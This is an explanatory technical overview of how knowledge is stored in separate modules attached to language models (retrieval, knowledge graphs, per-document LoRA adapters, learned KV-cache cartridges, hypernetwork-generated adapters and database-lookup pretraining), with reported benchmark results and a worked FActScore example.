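# Modular knowledge injection and control of factuality in language models

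## What is a knowledge module, and why separate knowledge from the model?

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Its factual knowledge is normally stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, mixed in with its grammar, style and reasoning. A knowledge module is a part of a language system that holds particular knowledge and that an operator can attach, swap or remove. Modules attach to a shared network called the base model, which supplies language and general skills. A module can be a folder of notes, a database of facts, a small set of extra weights or a block of the network itself.

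Parametric knowledge, which is stored in a model's weights, is hard to manage. *Mixture-of-Memories* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways it can fail: a fact may appear too rarely in the training text for the model to learn it reliably, the wording of a question may fail to elicit it, or the world may have changed since training ended. An operator who wants to correct such a fact, or to keep one customer's documents out of another customer's answers, has no obvious part of the network to change.

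*Barack's Wife Hillary* (2019) introduced an early and clear alternative, the knowledge graph language model (KGLM), which generates ordinary words from its own weights but can copy names, dates and places from an outside knowledge graph. A knowledge graph stores facts in the form (entity, relation, entity), and KGLM used a public one, Wikidata. When the graph listed Barack Obama's birth date as 1961-08-04, the model's top three tokens after "Barack Obama was born on" were "August", "4" and "1961". The researchers then changed the stored date to 2013-03-21 without changing the network, and the top three became "March", "21" and "2013".

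KGLM does this by making a few extra predictions before each word. It estimates whether the next word is ordinary, mentions a new entity, or mentions something related to an entity already in the text. In the last case, it picks the earlier entity and a relation, then copies the graph's entry for that pair. In a sentence about the video game Super Mario Land, it picks the game, then the relation "publication date", and copies "1989".

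After training on 600 articles, KGLM ranked the correct first token of a person's birth date highest 61% of the time. OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 model, trained on more than 8 million documents, did so 8% of the time. When the task was to name the state a city is in, KGLM scored 4% and GPT-2 scored 62%. KGLM often picked the wrong relation for this task, and a correct entry helps only if the model selects it.

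### How an ordinary language model holds facts

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the tokens so far, written p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). A program generates text by picking a likely token, appending it and repeating. The procedure is the same whether the next token is a matter of grammar, like "is" in "The capital of France is Paris", or a fact, like "Paris".

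KGLM used an LSTM, an older kind of network. Most language models since have been transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network called the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. In the standard design, attention has four weight matrices and the MLP has two (Hu, Shen and colleagues, *LoRA*, 2021).

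During training, the network predicts the next token in real text. A program then computes the gradient, which is the direction to move each weight to make the correct token more probable, and adjusts the weights slightly in that direction. After a very large number of these steps, the network predicts well, but no step assigns a fact to a particular place in the network.

Much of the factual recall happens in the MLPs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes them as a switchboard: when a feature of the input, such as the identity of a person, is strongly active, fixed connections in the MLP add associated information to the vector, for several facts at once. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, work out the arithmetic of such a store. Let a vector kᵢ stand for a question and vᵢ for its answer. The simplest memory adds all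 the pairs up into one matrix:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_F k_Fᵀ

Multiplying W by kᵢ gives vᵢ scaled by the squared length of kᵢ, plus some of every other answer vⱼ in proportion to the overlap between kⱼ and kᵢ. This second part, called cross-talk, vanishes only if the keys are all perpendicular. A space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, so a memory with more facts than dimensions always has some cross-talk. Garcia and colleagues prove that an MLP is exactly this kind of memory if a similarity measure defined by the MLP's own weights replaces plain overlap. In the idealised case of evenly spread vectors, their construction stores F facts in roughly F log F weights, the best rate information theory allows, with each weight helping to store many facts.

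This makes single facts hard to change. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) edited GPT-2 XL with ROME, a method that changes one fact by rewriting one MLP matrix. They edited the model to recommend a lawyer instead of a dentist for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. After a similar edit, it named Rome as the capital of Canada but still called Ottawa the capital when the sentence began with Ottawa.

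They also tested the narrower claim that two to five MLP neurons hold a given fact. They used ablation, which means switching off a component of the model. Setting one neuron of the model BERT to zero lowered the probability of "these", "those" and other plural words, as the claim would predict, but such edits changed the model's choice of word in at most 5.2% of cases. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs hold patterns of word use, which they decline to call knowledge, while Garcia and colleagues treat MLPs as fact stores. An operator doesn't need to settle this dispute, because on either view a single fact has no separate location in the model.

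### Four places to keep knowledge separate

The most familiar place for added knowledge is **text in the prompt**. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words, turned each chunk and each question into a vector, and gave the generating model the question joined with the best-matching chunks.

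The text can come from sources other than an encyclopedia. *Knoll* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2025) uses the term "knowledge module" for text that users write and share, such as a laboratory's advice on writing papers. A browser extension adds this text to chatbot prompts when it seems relevant. When a query needed outside knowledge, annotators preferred the answer with the added text 81.5% of the time. Adding text to other queries could make the answer worse. For example, when one user asked for grammar corrections to an essay, the extension added the assignment's guidelines, and the model edited the content as well.

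**Records in a database** are more rigid. Examples include KGLM's graph and the store of question-and-answer pairs in Lu and colleagues' system. That system looks up the closest entry once per question, and a small classifier estimates whether the stored answer is correct. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system copies the answer exactly. Otherwise, the neural part of the system answers alone. Adding a fact requires one new entry and no training.

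**Small adapters** store knowledge in a small set of weights separate from the original model's. The most common type is the LoRA adapter, a pair of low-rank matrices that are trained while the original weights stay fixed. In the notation of *MAP* (2025), an n × m weight matrix W becomes W + AB, where A is n × r, B is r × m, and the rank r is much smaller than n or m. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the base model when training begins.

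An adapter is much smaller than the model it modifies. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has a width of 12,288, so one square attention matrix holds 12,288 × 12,288 = 150,994,944 weights. At rank 4, A and B together hold 2 × 4 × 12,288 = 98,304, or one weight for every 1,536 in the original. Hu and colleagues could store an adapter for the whole of GPT-3 in 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model. They trained their adapters for tasks such as summarising conversations. Training an adapter to hold the contents of one document came later.

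The fourth place is **dedicated weights inside the network**. Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this at toy scale. They gave a one-layer transformer an MLP that stored facts about books and their authors, then swapped in a new MLP with 10% of the facts changed. The swap scored 0.999 on a scale from 0 to 1 that covers changed facts, unchanged facts and paraphrases, while the best method that edited the existing weights scored 0.550. The experiment doesn't show how well the swap would work in a large pretrained model, where MLPs do more than store facts. Other designs reserve blocks of a larger network for learned memories or for sensitive knowledge that a developer may later want to remove.

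A system with several modules needs a router, a rule or small network that decides which modules act on an input. The term is also used in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of several parallel subnetworks, called experts. Designers use this arrangement to make models bigger, which doesn't require each expert to cover a particular subject.

Lu and colleagues' router does choose among sources of knowledge. For each token it mixes the predictions of a frozen base model and two trained memories:

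p = π₁p₁ + π₂p₂ + π₃p₃

The three π values add up to one, and they depend on how uncertain the base model is and how far the memories disagree with it. Ablating a memory here means setting its π to zero and rescaling the others. Lu and colleagues deliberately kept their fact store out of this formula because a router trained while the store is empty learns to give it almost no weight. The router keeps doing so after someone fills the store, so an attached module can have no effect.

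The four places give an operator quite different powers:

| Where the knowledge sits | Inspect | Edit | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | Read it, and see which passages went in | Rewrite the document | Leave it out of the prompt |
| Records in a database | Read each entry | Change one entry | Delete the entry or disconnect the store |
| Adapter | Only by questioning the model, since the contents are numbers | Retrain the adapter | Subtract AB, which restores W |
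| Dedicated weights | Only by questioning the model, though the location is known | Retrain or replace the block | Set the block's output to zero |

### Three aims

Storing knowledge separately from the model can serve three aims: that the output follows the module, that the output is true, and that the knowledge is unavailable without the module. Success at one is little evidence of success at the others. When the KGLM researchers changed Obama's birth date to one in 2013, the output followed the module but was false. The demonstration also didn't test whether the knowledge was unavailable without the module, because the researchers replaced the date rather than deleting it.

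Lewis and colleagues tested on a larger scale whether a system's answers follow its index. They built one index from the Wikipedia of December 2016 and another from that of December 2018, then asked who held 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands in between. With the matching index, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 ones. With the wrong index, those figures fell to 12% and 4%. Swapping the index clearly changed most of the answers. It is unclear why the system still named 12% of the 2016 leaders with the 2018 index; the names may have come from the network's weights or from 2018 articles that mention former office holders.

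Whether a model's output is true depends on what the module contains as well as on whether the model uses it, because a model that follows its module faithfully will repeat the module's mistakes. Lewis and colleagues warn that no outside source, including Wikipedia, is likely ever to be entirely factual.

Removing a module doesn't remove information stored in the base model, so the same information may still be available. On Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine questions, Lewis and colleagues' system answered 11.8% correctly even when no retrieved passage contained the answer. Clues in the passages may explain part of that figure. Stronger evidence comes from another check, in which they gave the generating model only the words "The Sun", with no passages, and it completed Hemingway's title, *The Sun Also Rises*. Deleting every document about Hemingway from the index would not have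 prevented this.

### Measuring factual precision

A text is rarely entirely true or entirely false. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) reports that biographies written by the 2023 version of ChatGPT averaged 4.4 pieces of information per sentence, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. It measures factual precision, the share of separate claims in an output that a trusted source supports.

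In an invented example, a model writes, "Ada Renwick was a Scottish botanist, born in Perth in 1902. She catalogued the mosses of Skye and won a national science medal in 1951." The trusted source is a short encyclopedia entry that reads, "Ada Renwick (1902–1978), Scottish botanist, born in Dundee, catalogued the mosses of Skye." The scorer splits the output into claims and checks each one against the entry.

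| Claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| Renwick was Scottish | Yes |
| Renwick was a botanist | Yes |
| She was born in Perth | No, the entry has Dundee |
| She was born in 1902 | Yes |
| She catalogued the mosses of Skye | Yes |
| She won a national science medal | No, the entry has no medal |
| She won it in 1951 | No |

Factual precision is 4/7, or 57%. Scoring by whole sentences would have given zero, since each sentence contains at least one unsupported claim. A model's overall score is its average precision across outputs, excluding prompts it declined to answer.

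In the example, Renwick may really have won a medal that the entry omits, but the claim still counts as unsupported. The measure also ignores missing information, so the single sentence "Renwick was a botanist" would score 100%. Min and colleagues advise reporting the number of claims and the rate of refusals alongside the score. They also assume that whether the source supports a claim is beyond dispute, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself.

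Factual precision shows how closely the output follows the module when it is scored against the module's own contents, and it is evidence about truth only when it is scored against an independent source. If someone changed Renwick's entry to say Perth, the same output's score would rise to 5/7 even though nothing in the world had changed. In systems that search, how closely the output follows its sources can differ from how true it is. A commercial search-based chatbot from 2023 scored 71.5% against Wikipedia, and its unsupported sentences carried citations about as often as its supported ones (37.6% versus 36.0%).

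Checking by hand cost Min and colleagues $4 per biography, so they automated it. One model splits the text into claims, a search finds relevant passages, and another model checks each claim against them. The best automatic versions produced average scores within two percentage points of the human average, but were less reliable on individual claims. *OpenFActScore* (2025) rebuilds the procedure with open models.

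Machine splitting of text into claims can be quite accurate. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 machine-split claims and found that one misstated the original text and 13 made no sense out of context. But accurate splitting does not guarantee better fact-checking. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes the evidence that splitting helps as mixed, because the extra step can add noise. The test material is also narrow. *TriQua* (2026) relies mainly on biographies because few other long texts come with human labels for each claim, and it found only moderate agreement between its two automatic judges.

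*SoK* points out that a text with a perfect score can still mislead, because readers infer more than the words state. For example, a biography might report that Renwick "was never convicted of theft". The source could fully support that claim, but the reader would still suspect her of something.

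## How is a document turned into a plug-in module?

The most direct way to turn a document into a module is to train a LoRA adapter on it. In *Training Plug-and-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation*, Caccia, Ansell and colleagues (2025) trained one adapter per document, for texts averaging about 5,000 tokens and longer ones averaging about 60,000. When a question concerns a document, the operator loads its adapter and leaves the document out of the prompt. The model then has to answer from its weights alone, which researchers call a closed-book set-up.

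Each adapter adds a pair of rank-16 matrices to every linear layer of the base model. The hard part is finding a training target that fills those matrices with facts the model can use.

### Why next-token training fails on one document

The obvious target is the one that produced the base model, next-token prediction. With the document's tokens written d₁, d₂, … and the adapter's weights θ, training minimises

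L = −Σₜ log p(dₜ | d₁, …, dₜ₋₁; θ)

A single document supplies only a few thousand tokens, and the adapter can lower its training loss by memorizing their exact order. An adapter trained on the line "Ada Renwick (1902–1978), Scottish botanist, born in Dundee" might complete that line perfectly and still give the wrong answer to "Which city did Renwick come from?"

In Caccia and colleagues' tests on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and articles, this kind of training didn't help. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, scored 27.8% without an adapter and 27.0% with one. Guessing would score 25%. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) saw the same pattern with a different kind of module, trained on company financial filings. After next-token training of the module, the model could reproduce the text almost perfectly but did poorly on most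 other requests about it.

### Deep context distillation

Caccia and colleagues' alternative uses the base model in two roles. The "teacher" has the document D in its prompt. The "student" doesn't have the document, but it has the adapter. Both process the same piece of text x, and training changes the adapter to bring the student's computations closer to the teacher's:

L = KL( p(x | D) ‖ p(x; θ) ) + Σₗ ‖hₗ(x | D) − hₗ(x; θ)‖₁ / ‖hₗ(x | D)‖₁

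The first term compares the teacher's and student's next-token probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the sum over all tokens of p log(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose x is "Renwick was born in", and the teacher gives "Dundee" a probability of 0.9 while the student gives it 0.1. If we treat all other tokens as one, the divergence is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), or about 1.76. Once training has raised the student's probability to 0.8, the divergence is about 0.04.

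The second term compares the hidden states hₗ, the vectors each layer l outputs. It adds up the absolute differences and divides by the size of the teacher's vector, so that layers with large values don't dominate. The gradient reaches only the adapter.

This target carries more information than the next token because the teacher supplies a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the hidden states give each layer's adapter its own values to match. In a smaller test on NarrativeQA, the dataset with the longer documents, Phi-3 (a Microsoft model with about 3 billion weights) scored 23.1 with both the probabilities and the hidden states, 21.7 with the probabilities alone and 18.8 with the hidden states alone.

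The remaining choice is the text x. In the document-only version, x comes from the document itself. A program cuts out two consecutive chunks. The teacher predicts the second chunk with the first in its prompt, and the student predicts it without the first. The adapter therefore has to supply whatever in the first chunk helps predict the second. This needs no extra data, but the adapter learns little about facts that don't help predict the next chunk.

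The synthetic version avoids this by having the base model write summaries of each 2,048-token chunk, or questions and answers about it. The teacher then processes this text with the chunk in its prompt, and the student processes it without the chunk. To match the teacher on an answer, the student needs the fact that the answer states, and training can store that fact only in the adapter.

| What Llama 3.1 8B had to work with | QuALITY | NarrativeQA |
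|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its own weights | 27.8 | 12.5 |
| Adapter, next-token loss | 27.0 | 17.9 |
| Adapter, document-only distillation | 31.1 | 24.5 |
| Adapter, distillation on summaries and questions | 39.0 | 27.3 |
| Retrieved passages in the prompt (RAG) | 41.0 | 28.2 |
| Whole document in the prompt | 46.0 | 38.0 |

The QuALITY figures are percentages of correct choices, and the NarrativeQA figures are ROUGE-L scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how much the wording of a free-form answer overlaps with a human answer. On both sets, the best adapter recovers about three-fifths of what the model gains from having the whole document in its prompt, and it comes within two points of RAG. Caccia and colleagues told every system which document each question was about, so the scores don't reflect the difficulty of finding the right module. The scores also exclude a second adapter, trained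 for question answering, that raises the results further.

Synthetic text accounts for much of the gain even without distillation. Caccia and colleagues had GPT-4o, a stronger model, write summaries and questions for the QuALITY documents. They added a public set of machine-written descriptions of how the people and things in each document relate to one another. Next-token training on all of this text scored 36.6, and distillation scored 40.0. With the summaries alone, the scores were 32.1 and 38.3, a wider gap. So distillation matters most when the synthetic text is less varied, and someone with plenty of varied text could get most of the gain from next-token training. More text also helped. On the smaller NarrativeQA test, going from two summaries per chunk to sixteen raised the score from 20.4 to 24.4.

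### Grouping documents by access rights

An adapter can also cover many documents. Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *AdapterSwap* for organisations where different staff may see different files. They sort the documents by access rights and train one adapter per group. In their illustration, a cardiologist and a finance officer at a hospital ask what an average cardiac visit costs. The system answers the cardiologist using adapters trained on patient records. It never loads those adapters for the finance officer, so that answer draws on payroll and supply costs instead.

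To choose an adapter, the system turns the query into a vector and ranks the adapters by how well the query matches samples of their training text. It then removes any adapter the user isn't allowed to access. In tests that used 21 websites to represent 21 access groups, the correct adapter ranked first 69% to 81% of the time, depending on the base model.

Fleshman and colleagues measured knowledge by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. They gave the model the first half of a document and measured its perplexity on the second half. For Llama 2 7B, perplexity was 2.4 when the system could use every adapter and 15.2 when it could not use the relevant one. Deleting documents and retraining their adapter similarly raised perplexity from 1.8 to 11.9. Retraining one adapter took up to 80 times less compute than fine-tuning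 on the whole collection.

These differences are large, but they measure recall of a document's wording, and an adapter that recalls wording well may help little in answering questions. The test does give useful evidence about access, since a user without the adapter loses most of the ability to reproduce the restricted text, at least where the base model had not already learned it.

Later systems keep the idea but vary the size of the group. *AC-LoRA* keeps a separate adapter for each permissioned dataset and picks adapters by the user's permissions and the similarity of the query. When it picks several, it uses the similarity scores to merge their responses, which avoids training a router. Grimes, Kuo and colleagues, in *Memory Adapters Enable Fast, Flexible Knowledge Unlearning in LLMs*, confine the training updates from each document to its own small set of weights, so an operator can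 include or exclude any combination of documents for each query.

### Parametric RAG

In *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Su, Yan and colleagues (2025) keep RAG's search for relevant passages but replace the passages with adapters. Before any question arrives, the base model rewrites each passage once and generates three questions with answers. A rank-2 adapter in the MLP layers is then trained on sequences made of the passage, a question and its answer, with next-token loss on every token.

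For each question, an ordinary keyword search finds the three best-matching passages. The system adds their adapters to the model's weights, W′ = W + α(A₁B₁ᵀ + A₂B₂ᵀ + A₃B₃ᵀ), where α is a fixed scaling factor. This temporary model then answers the question without any passages in its prompt.

The training sequences include the passage, so the model can copy the answer from it and the adapter has less need to store the fact. *FCPRAG* (2026), a successor, therefore mixes in examples that leave the passage out.

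Su and colleagues scored answers by F1, which rises with words shared with the reference answer and falls with extra ones. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia article, Llama 3 8B scored 35.6 with adapters and 22.8 with ordinary RAG. The adapters also scored higher on the other three question sets. With a 1-billion-weight model, ordinary RAG scored higher on HotpotQA, at 26.7 against 20.0 for adapters. Putting the rewritten passages and generated questions into the prompt did not produce the same gains, so the extra text alone doesn't explain them.

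The adapters' gains over RAG may come partly from learning the form of the answers. Su and colleagues tried a version in which every adapter started from weights trained on 600 question-and-answer pairs from the benchmarks, and the HotpotQA score rose from 35.6 to 45.0. None of the pairs were test questions, so the improvement most likely came from practice at answering in the expected style. The ordinary passage adapters also train on questions with answers, but the model in the RAG comparison does not.

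Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, show that F1 can mislead. They tested an earlier system, Generative Adapter, on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. The adapted model scored an F1 of 63.2 without the passage in its prompt, while the base model scored 51.9 with it. The adapted model scored higher because its answers were much shorter, but they contained only 64.3% of the words in the reference answers, against 91.9% for the base model.

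### Loading experts when the model is uncertain

Parametric RAG loads its adapters once, before the answer begins. Yue, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Mixture-of-Experts for Parametric Knowledge Injection*, load them partway through an answer, at points where the model seems to lack knowledge. They call their adapters experts, but they train each one separately on a single passage instead of training the experts and router together, as in a normal mixture of experts.

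Before generating each token, the system computes the entropy of the model's predictions, −Σ p log p, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens are plausible. If the entropy exceeds 2.0, the system searches for passages that match the question and the answer so far, and adds the adapters for the best three. These adapters stay in place until the entropy next crosses the threshold.

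Switching adapters mid-answer can leave the model with an outdated KV cache. This cache stores two vectors, a key and a value, from every attention layer for each token processed, so that the model needn't compute them again for later tokens. If the adapter is in an early layer, switching it changes the keys and values that later layers would compute, so the model must either recompute the saved ones or carry on with outdated ones. Yue and colleagues avoid this by putting their adapters only in the MLP of the last layer, which comes after all the attention layers.

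With Llama 3.2 1B, the system had a higher F1 score than ordinary RAG on HotpotQA (25.5 against 24.6) and on ComplexWebQuestions, a set of multi-step questions (34.8 against 23.8). With Qwen2.5 1.5B, another small model, ordinary RAG was slightly ahead on HotpotQA. The system also took longer per question than ordinary RAG (2.7 seconds against 1.9).

Yue and colleagues' own checks cast doubt on whether the experts supply facts. When they kept the entropy trigger but picked experts at random, the share of exactly correct HotpotQA answers fell from 18.0% to 17.7%, or one question in 300, and F1 fell by 1.5 points. Picking experts with an "oracle-style" router did no better than keyword search. When they removed 99% of the experts, accuracy fell by one question on HotpotQA and rose slightly on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions.

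They take the last result as a sign that the design is robust to the number of experts, and the drop in F1 as a sign that selection matters. It seems more likely that most of the benefit comes from something all the experts share, such as a habit of answering briefly. If each expert held the facts of its passage in usable form, losing 99% of the experts should hurt performance. The timing of the switch does matter, since loading experts constantly cut exact answers to 12.0%.

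A random-module control like this one is easy to run and would be a good addition to every experiment of this kind. Without it, a higher score after loading a document's adapter could come from the document or from the adapter's general effect on the model.

### Learned caches

A module can also be a KV cache. When a document is in the prompt, the model computes keys and values for the document's tokens, and later tokens attend to them. Eyuboglu and colleagues train a much shorter set of keys and values, which they call a cartridge, to have the same effect. The model's weights don't change. The attention layers process a cartridge as if it were a few hundred or a few thousand extra tokens before the question.

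Training starts from the keys and values of the document's opening tokens, which works far better than starting from random numbers. The base model then generates conversations about chunks of the document. Five kinds of instruction, such as requests for a summary or a practical use of the material, keep the conversations varied. The loss is the KL term from Caccia and colleagues' formula, without the hidden states.

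On average across tests by Eyuboglu and colleagues, cartridges matched the model with the full text in its prompt while using 38.6 times less memory. One cartridge held a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with few speakers, although the model could read only 128,000 tokens at a time. The researchers also trained LoRA adapters on the same data. Cartridges did better on questions about the documents and lowered performance on other tasks much less. As the adapters grew from 0.15 to 1.06 gigabytes, accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. With cartridges of about the same sizes, it fell only to 54.3%.

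In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) trained one cartridge per document. Qwen3 8B's accuracy on QuALITY was 43.6% without the document, 82.5% with its text in the prompt, and between 76% and 79% with its cartridge, even when the cartridge was 100 times shorter than the text. The cartridges therefore provided about 85% or more of the improvement that the text did, compared with 60% for Caccia and colleagues' adapters. The two studies used different base models, so the form of the module may not be the only reason for the difference.

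Dense material compresses less well. On questions that require calculations from company reports, accuracy was 66.8% with the text, 62.7% with a cartridge half as long and 23.0% with one a hundredth as long. Part of the loss comes from the synthetic questions. Hardalov and colleagues found that the original method produced questions about a report's commentary and neglected the figures in its tables. They improved coverage by having a larger model write 20 questions at a time, with instructions to cover different facts.

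In tests where a search had to choose the cartridges, as it would in realistic use, they matched or beat ordinary RAG with a quarter to a third of the prompt tokens. This required training the cartridges together, because separately trained cartridges interfere with one another when the system loads many at once.

### Generating an adapter in one pass

All these methods require a new round of training for every document. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, can avoid this. After one long training run, it takes in a new document and immediately produces an adapter.

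In Charakorn and colleagues' method, the frozen base model processes the document and produces a vector for each token at each layer. A hypernetwork with 309 million weights condenses each layer's vectors into eight, however long the text is, and turns each of the eight into one row and one column of a rank-8 adapter. The method splits documents of more than 8,000 tokens into chunks and stacks the resulting adapters, so a document with three chunks gets an adapter of rank 24.

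The training objective is context distillation again, but the weights that change are the hypernetwork's, φ, and the average runs over many documents c, questions x and answers y:

minimise over φ: E[ KL( p(y | x, c) ‖ p(y | x; H_φ(c)) ) ]

Here H_φ(c) is the adapter that the hypernetwork produces for document c. The training set had about 3.2 million texts, most of them educational web pages with ten generated questions each.

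On SQuAD, Gemma 2 2B with an adapter generated by a hypernetwork reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in the prompt. Generating the adapter took less than a second. In a test on 100 SQuAD questions, distilling each passage separately with 100 generated questions took more than ten minutes per passage and reached 65.0%, while the hypernetwork reached 86.6%. Charakorn and colleagues expect separate distillation to score higher than the hypernetwork with hundreds or thousands of questions per passage.

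The generated adapters did less well on longer documents. On one set of long-document questions, they reached 86% of the score achieved with the document in the prompt, but on two others, MultiFieldQA and QASPER, they reached only about half. With Mistral 7B as the base model, neither generated adapters nor separate distillation did much better on long documents than providing no document.

A generated adapter can also worsen a model's answers to unrelated questions. Charakorn and colleagues generated an adapter from the sentence "You are a useful assistant." and then asked the model SQuAD questions without the passages. Its score fell from 20.1 to 9.6, whereas it scored 21.1 with an adapter distilled separately from the same sentence. They suspect the cause is the training data, in which every question was about the text just given to the hypernetwork. Adding unrelated questions might fix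 this, but they did not test it.

Researchers have tried several other designs:

- An early version learned to imitate adapters that someone had already trained on single documents, as *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes. *Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Latent Routing of LoRA Adapters* (2025) found it less accurate than the adapters it imitated, and suggests that its input was too thin: one vector, from the document's last token.
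- *SHINE* (2026) first trains its hypernetwork to produce adapters from which the base model can reconstruct the document, then moves on to questions. Good question sets are rare, and reconstruction works with any text.
- *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) generates the adapter's weights for all layers jointly, whereas Charakorn and colleagues' hypernetwork treats each layer independently.

By November 2026, the technique had spread beyond ordinary documents. *vSFT* (2026) describes hypernetworks that turn code repositories and written skills for AI agents into adapters, and introduces another that updates an agent's weights from a supervisor's spoken or written feedback.

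### What a module costs

The methods differ widely in what it takes to make and keep one module.

| Method | What one module covers | Making it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled adapter (Caccia and colleagues) | One document, 8B model | 1,500 training steps, plus generating the synthetic text | About 84 MB |
| Parametric RAG (Su and colleagues) | One passage, 8B model | About as much computation as processing 12 times the passage's tokens | 4.72 MB |
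| Last-layer expert (Yue and colleagues) | One passage of about 100 words, 1B model | 10 seconds on one A100 graphics processor | 481 KiB |
| Cartridge (Eyuboglu and colleagues) | A collection of 100,000 tokens or more, 8B model | About 30 minutes on eight H100 graphics processors | Roughly 0.15 to 1 GB in the tests against LoRA |
| Generated adapter (Charakorn and colleagues) | One document, 2B model | Under a second, once the hypernetwork exists | Under 100 MB of memory in use |

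The module takes up 84 MB because rank-16 pairs on every linear layer of Llama 3.1 8B come to about 42 million weights, at two bytes each. A 5,000-token document takes up about 20 kilobytes as plain text, so the module is some 4,000 times larger than the document it encodes. It saves computation later, when the model answers questions without processing the document again. Su and colleagues estimate that their adapters use less computation than RAG overall once a system handles more than two queries per stored document.

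A large collection with few readers may never reach that point. Storing a 4.72 MB adapter for each of the 21 million Wikipedia chunks in Lewis and colleagues' index would take about 99 terabytes. Yue and colleagues' smaller experts would need about 10 terabytes and 58,000 hours on an A100. Su and colleagues suggest making adapters only for the most popular documents and using ordinary RAG for the rest, since most web pages get almost no visitors.

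An operator who upgrades the base model also has to rebuild the whole collection of adapters or cartridges, because each one fits only the model it came from. Text in a database works with any model. *Internalizer* (2026) reduces the rebuilding work for generated adapters. Most of its hypernetwork is the same for every base model, and only its thin input and output layers are model-specific, so little of it has to change for a new model. The operator still needs the original documents to generate the new adapters.

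## Can a model look facts up instead of memorising them?

An operator can correct a database entry in seconds, but the correction does little if the base model has memorised the old fact and answers from its weights. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) address this problem during pre-training, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a large body of text. Their limited memory language model (LMLM) learns to write a database query wherever a specific fact is needed. KGLM also copied facts from outside its weights, but it needed a ready-made knowledge graph, whereas LMLM's database comes from its own training text.

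### From a sentence to a lookup

The first step is to mark the facts in the text. A fact here is a triplet of entity, relation and value, such as (Napoleon, Birth Date, August 15, 1769). Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark a small set of passages. Because GPT-4o was given each whole passage, some of its queries relied on words that came later in the text, which a model writing from left to right would not have. To remove these, the researchers briefly trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the marked passages and discarded the tenth of queries that it predicted least accurately. They trained a second copy, the annotator, on the remainder and used it to mark the whole corpus.

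The annotator stores each triplet in the database and also inserts a lookup into the text. "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769." becomes a longer training sequence:

| Part of the sequence | Where it comes from | Counts in the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Napoleon was born on | Original text | Yes |
| A marker that opens the lookup, "Napoleon", a separator, "Birth Date", a marker that requests the value | Annotator | Yes |
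| August 15, 1769 | Database value | No |
| A marker that closes the lookup | Annotator | No |
| August 15, 1769. | Original text | Yes |

Training minimises the usual next-token loss with a switch mₜ on each token:

L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

The switch is 0 for the rows marked "No" and 1 for the others. The date appears twice, and only its second appearance counts towards the loss. To predict the first, the model would have to recall the date from its weights. By the second, the date is already in the preceding text, so the model can copy it. Training therefore rewards the model for writing the right question and copying the answer. The model could still memorise the date if it also appears in a sentence that the annotator failed to mark, because the ordinary loss applies there.

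The trained model writes "Napoleon was born on", opens a lookup, and writes the entity and relation as a query. A program then pauses the model, turns the query into a vector and compares it with the vector of every stored entity and relation. If the best match has a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 (identical directions score 1), the program inserts that entry's value and the model continues. Otherwise the program inserts "unknown". This matching lets a query for Napoleon's "Birthday" find the entry for his "Birth Date".

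### What the database adds

Zhao and colleagues used about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, from which the annotator extracted 54.6 million triplets. They trained models with 124 million to 382 million weights. For each one, they also trained a standard model of the same size on the same text without lookups.

| Model | FActScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 382 million weights | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
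| LMLM, 382 million weights | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| The same LMLM without its database | 12.8 | 38.5 | Not reported |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |

FActScore measures the factual precision of generated biographies. In T-REx, the model completes a Wikipedia sentence with a missing fact, and in PopQA it answers questions about obscure people and things. Lookups more than double the model's scores on FActScore and PopQA, and bring its performance close to that of a model 18 times its size.

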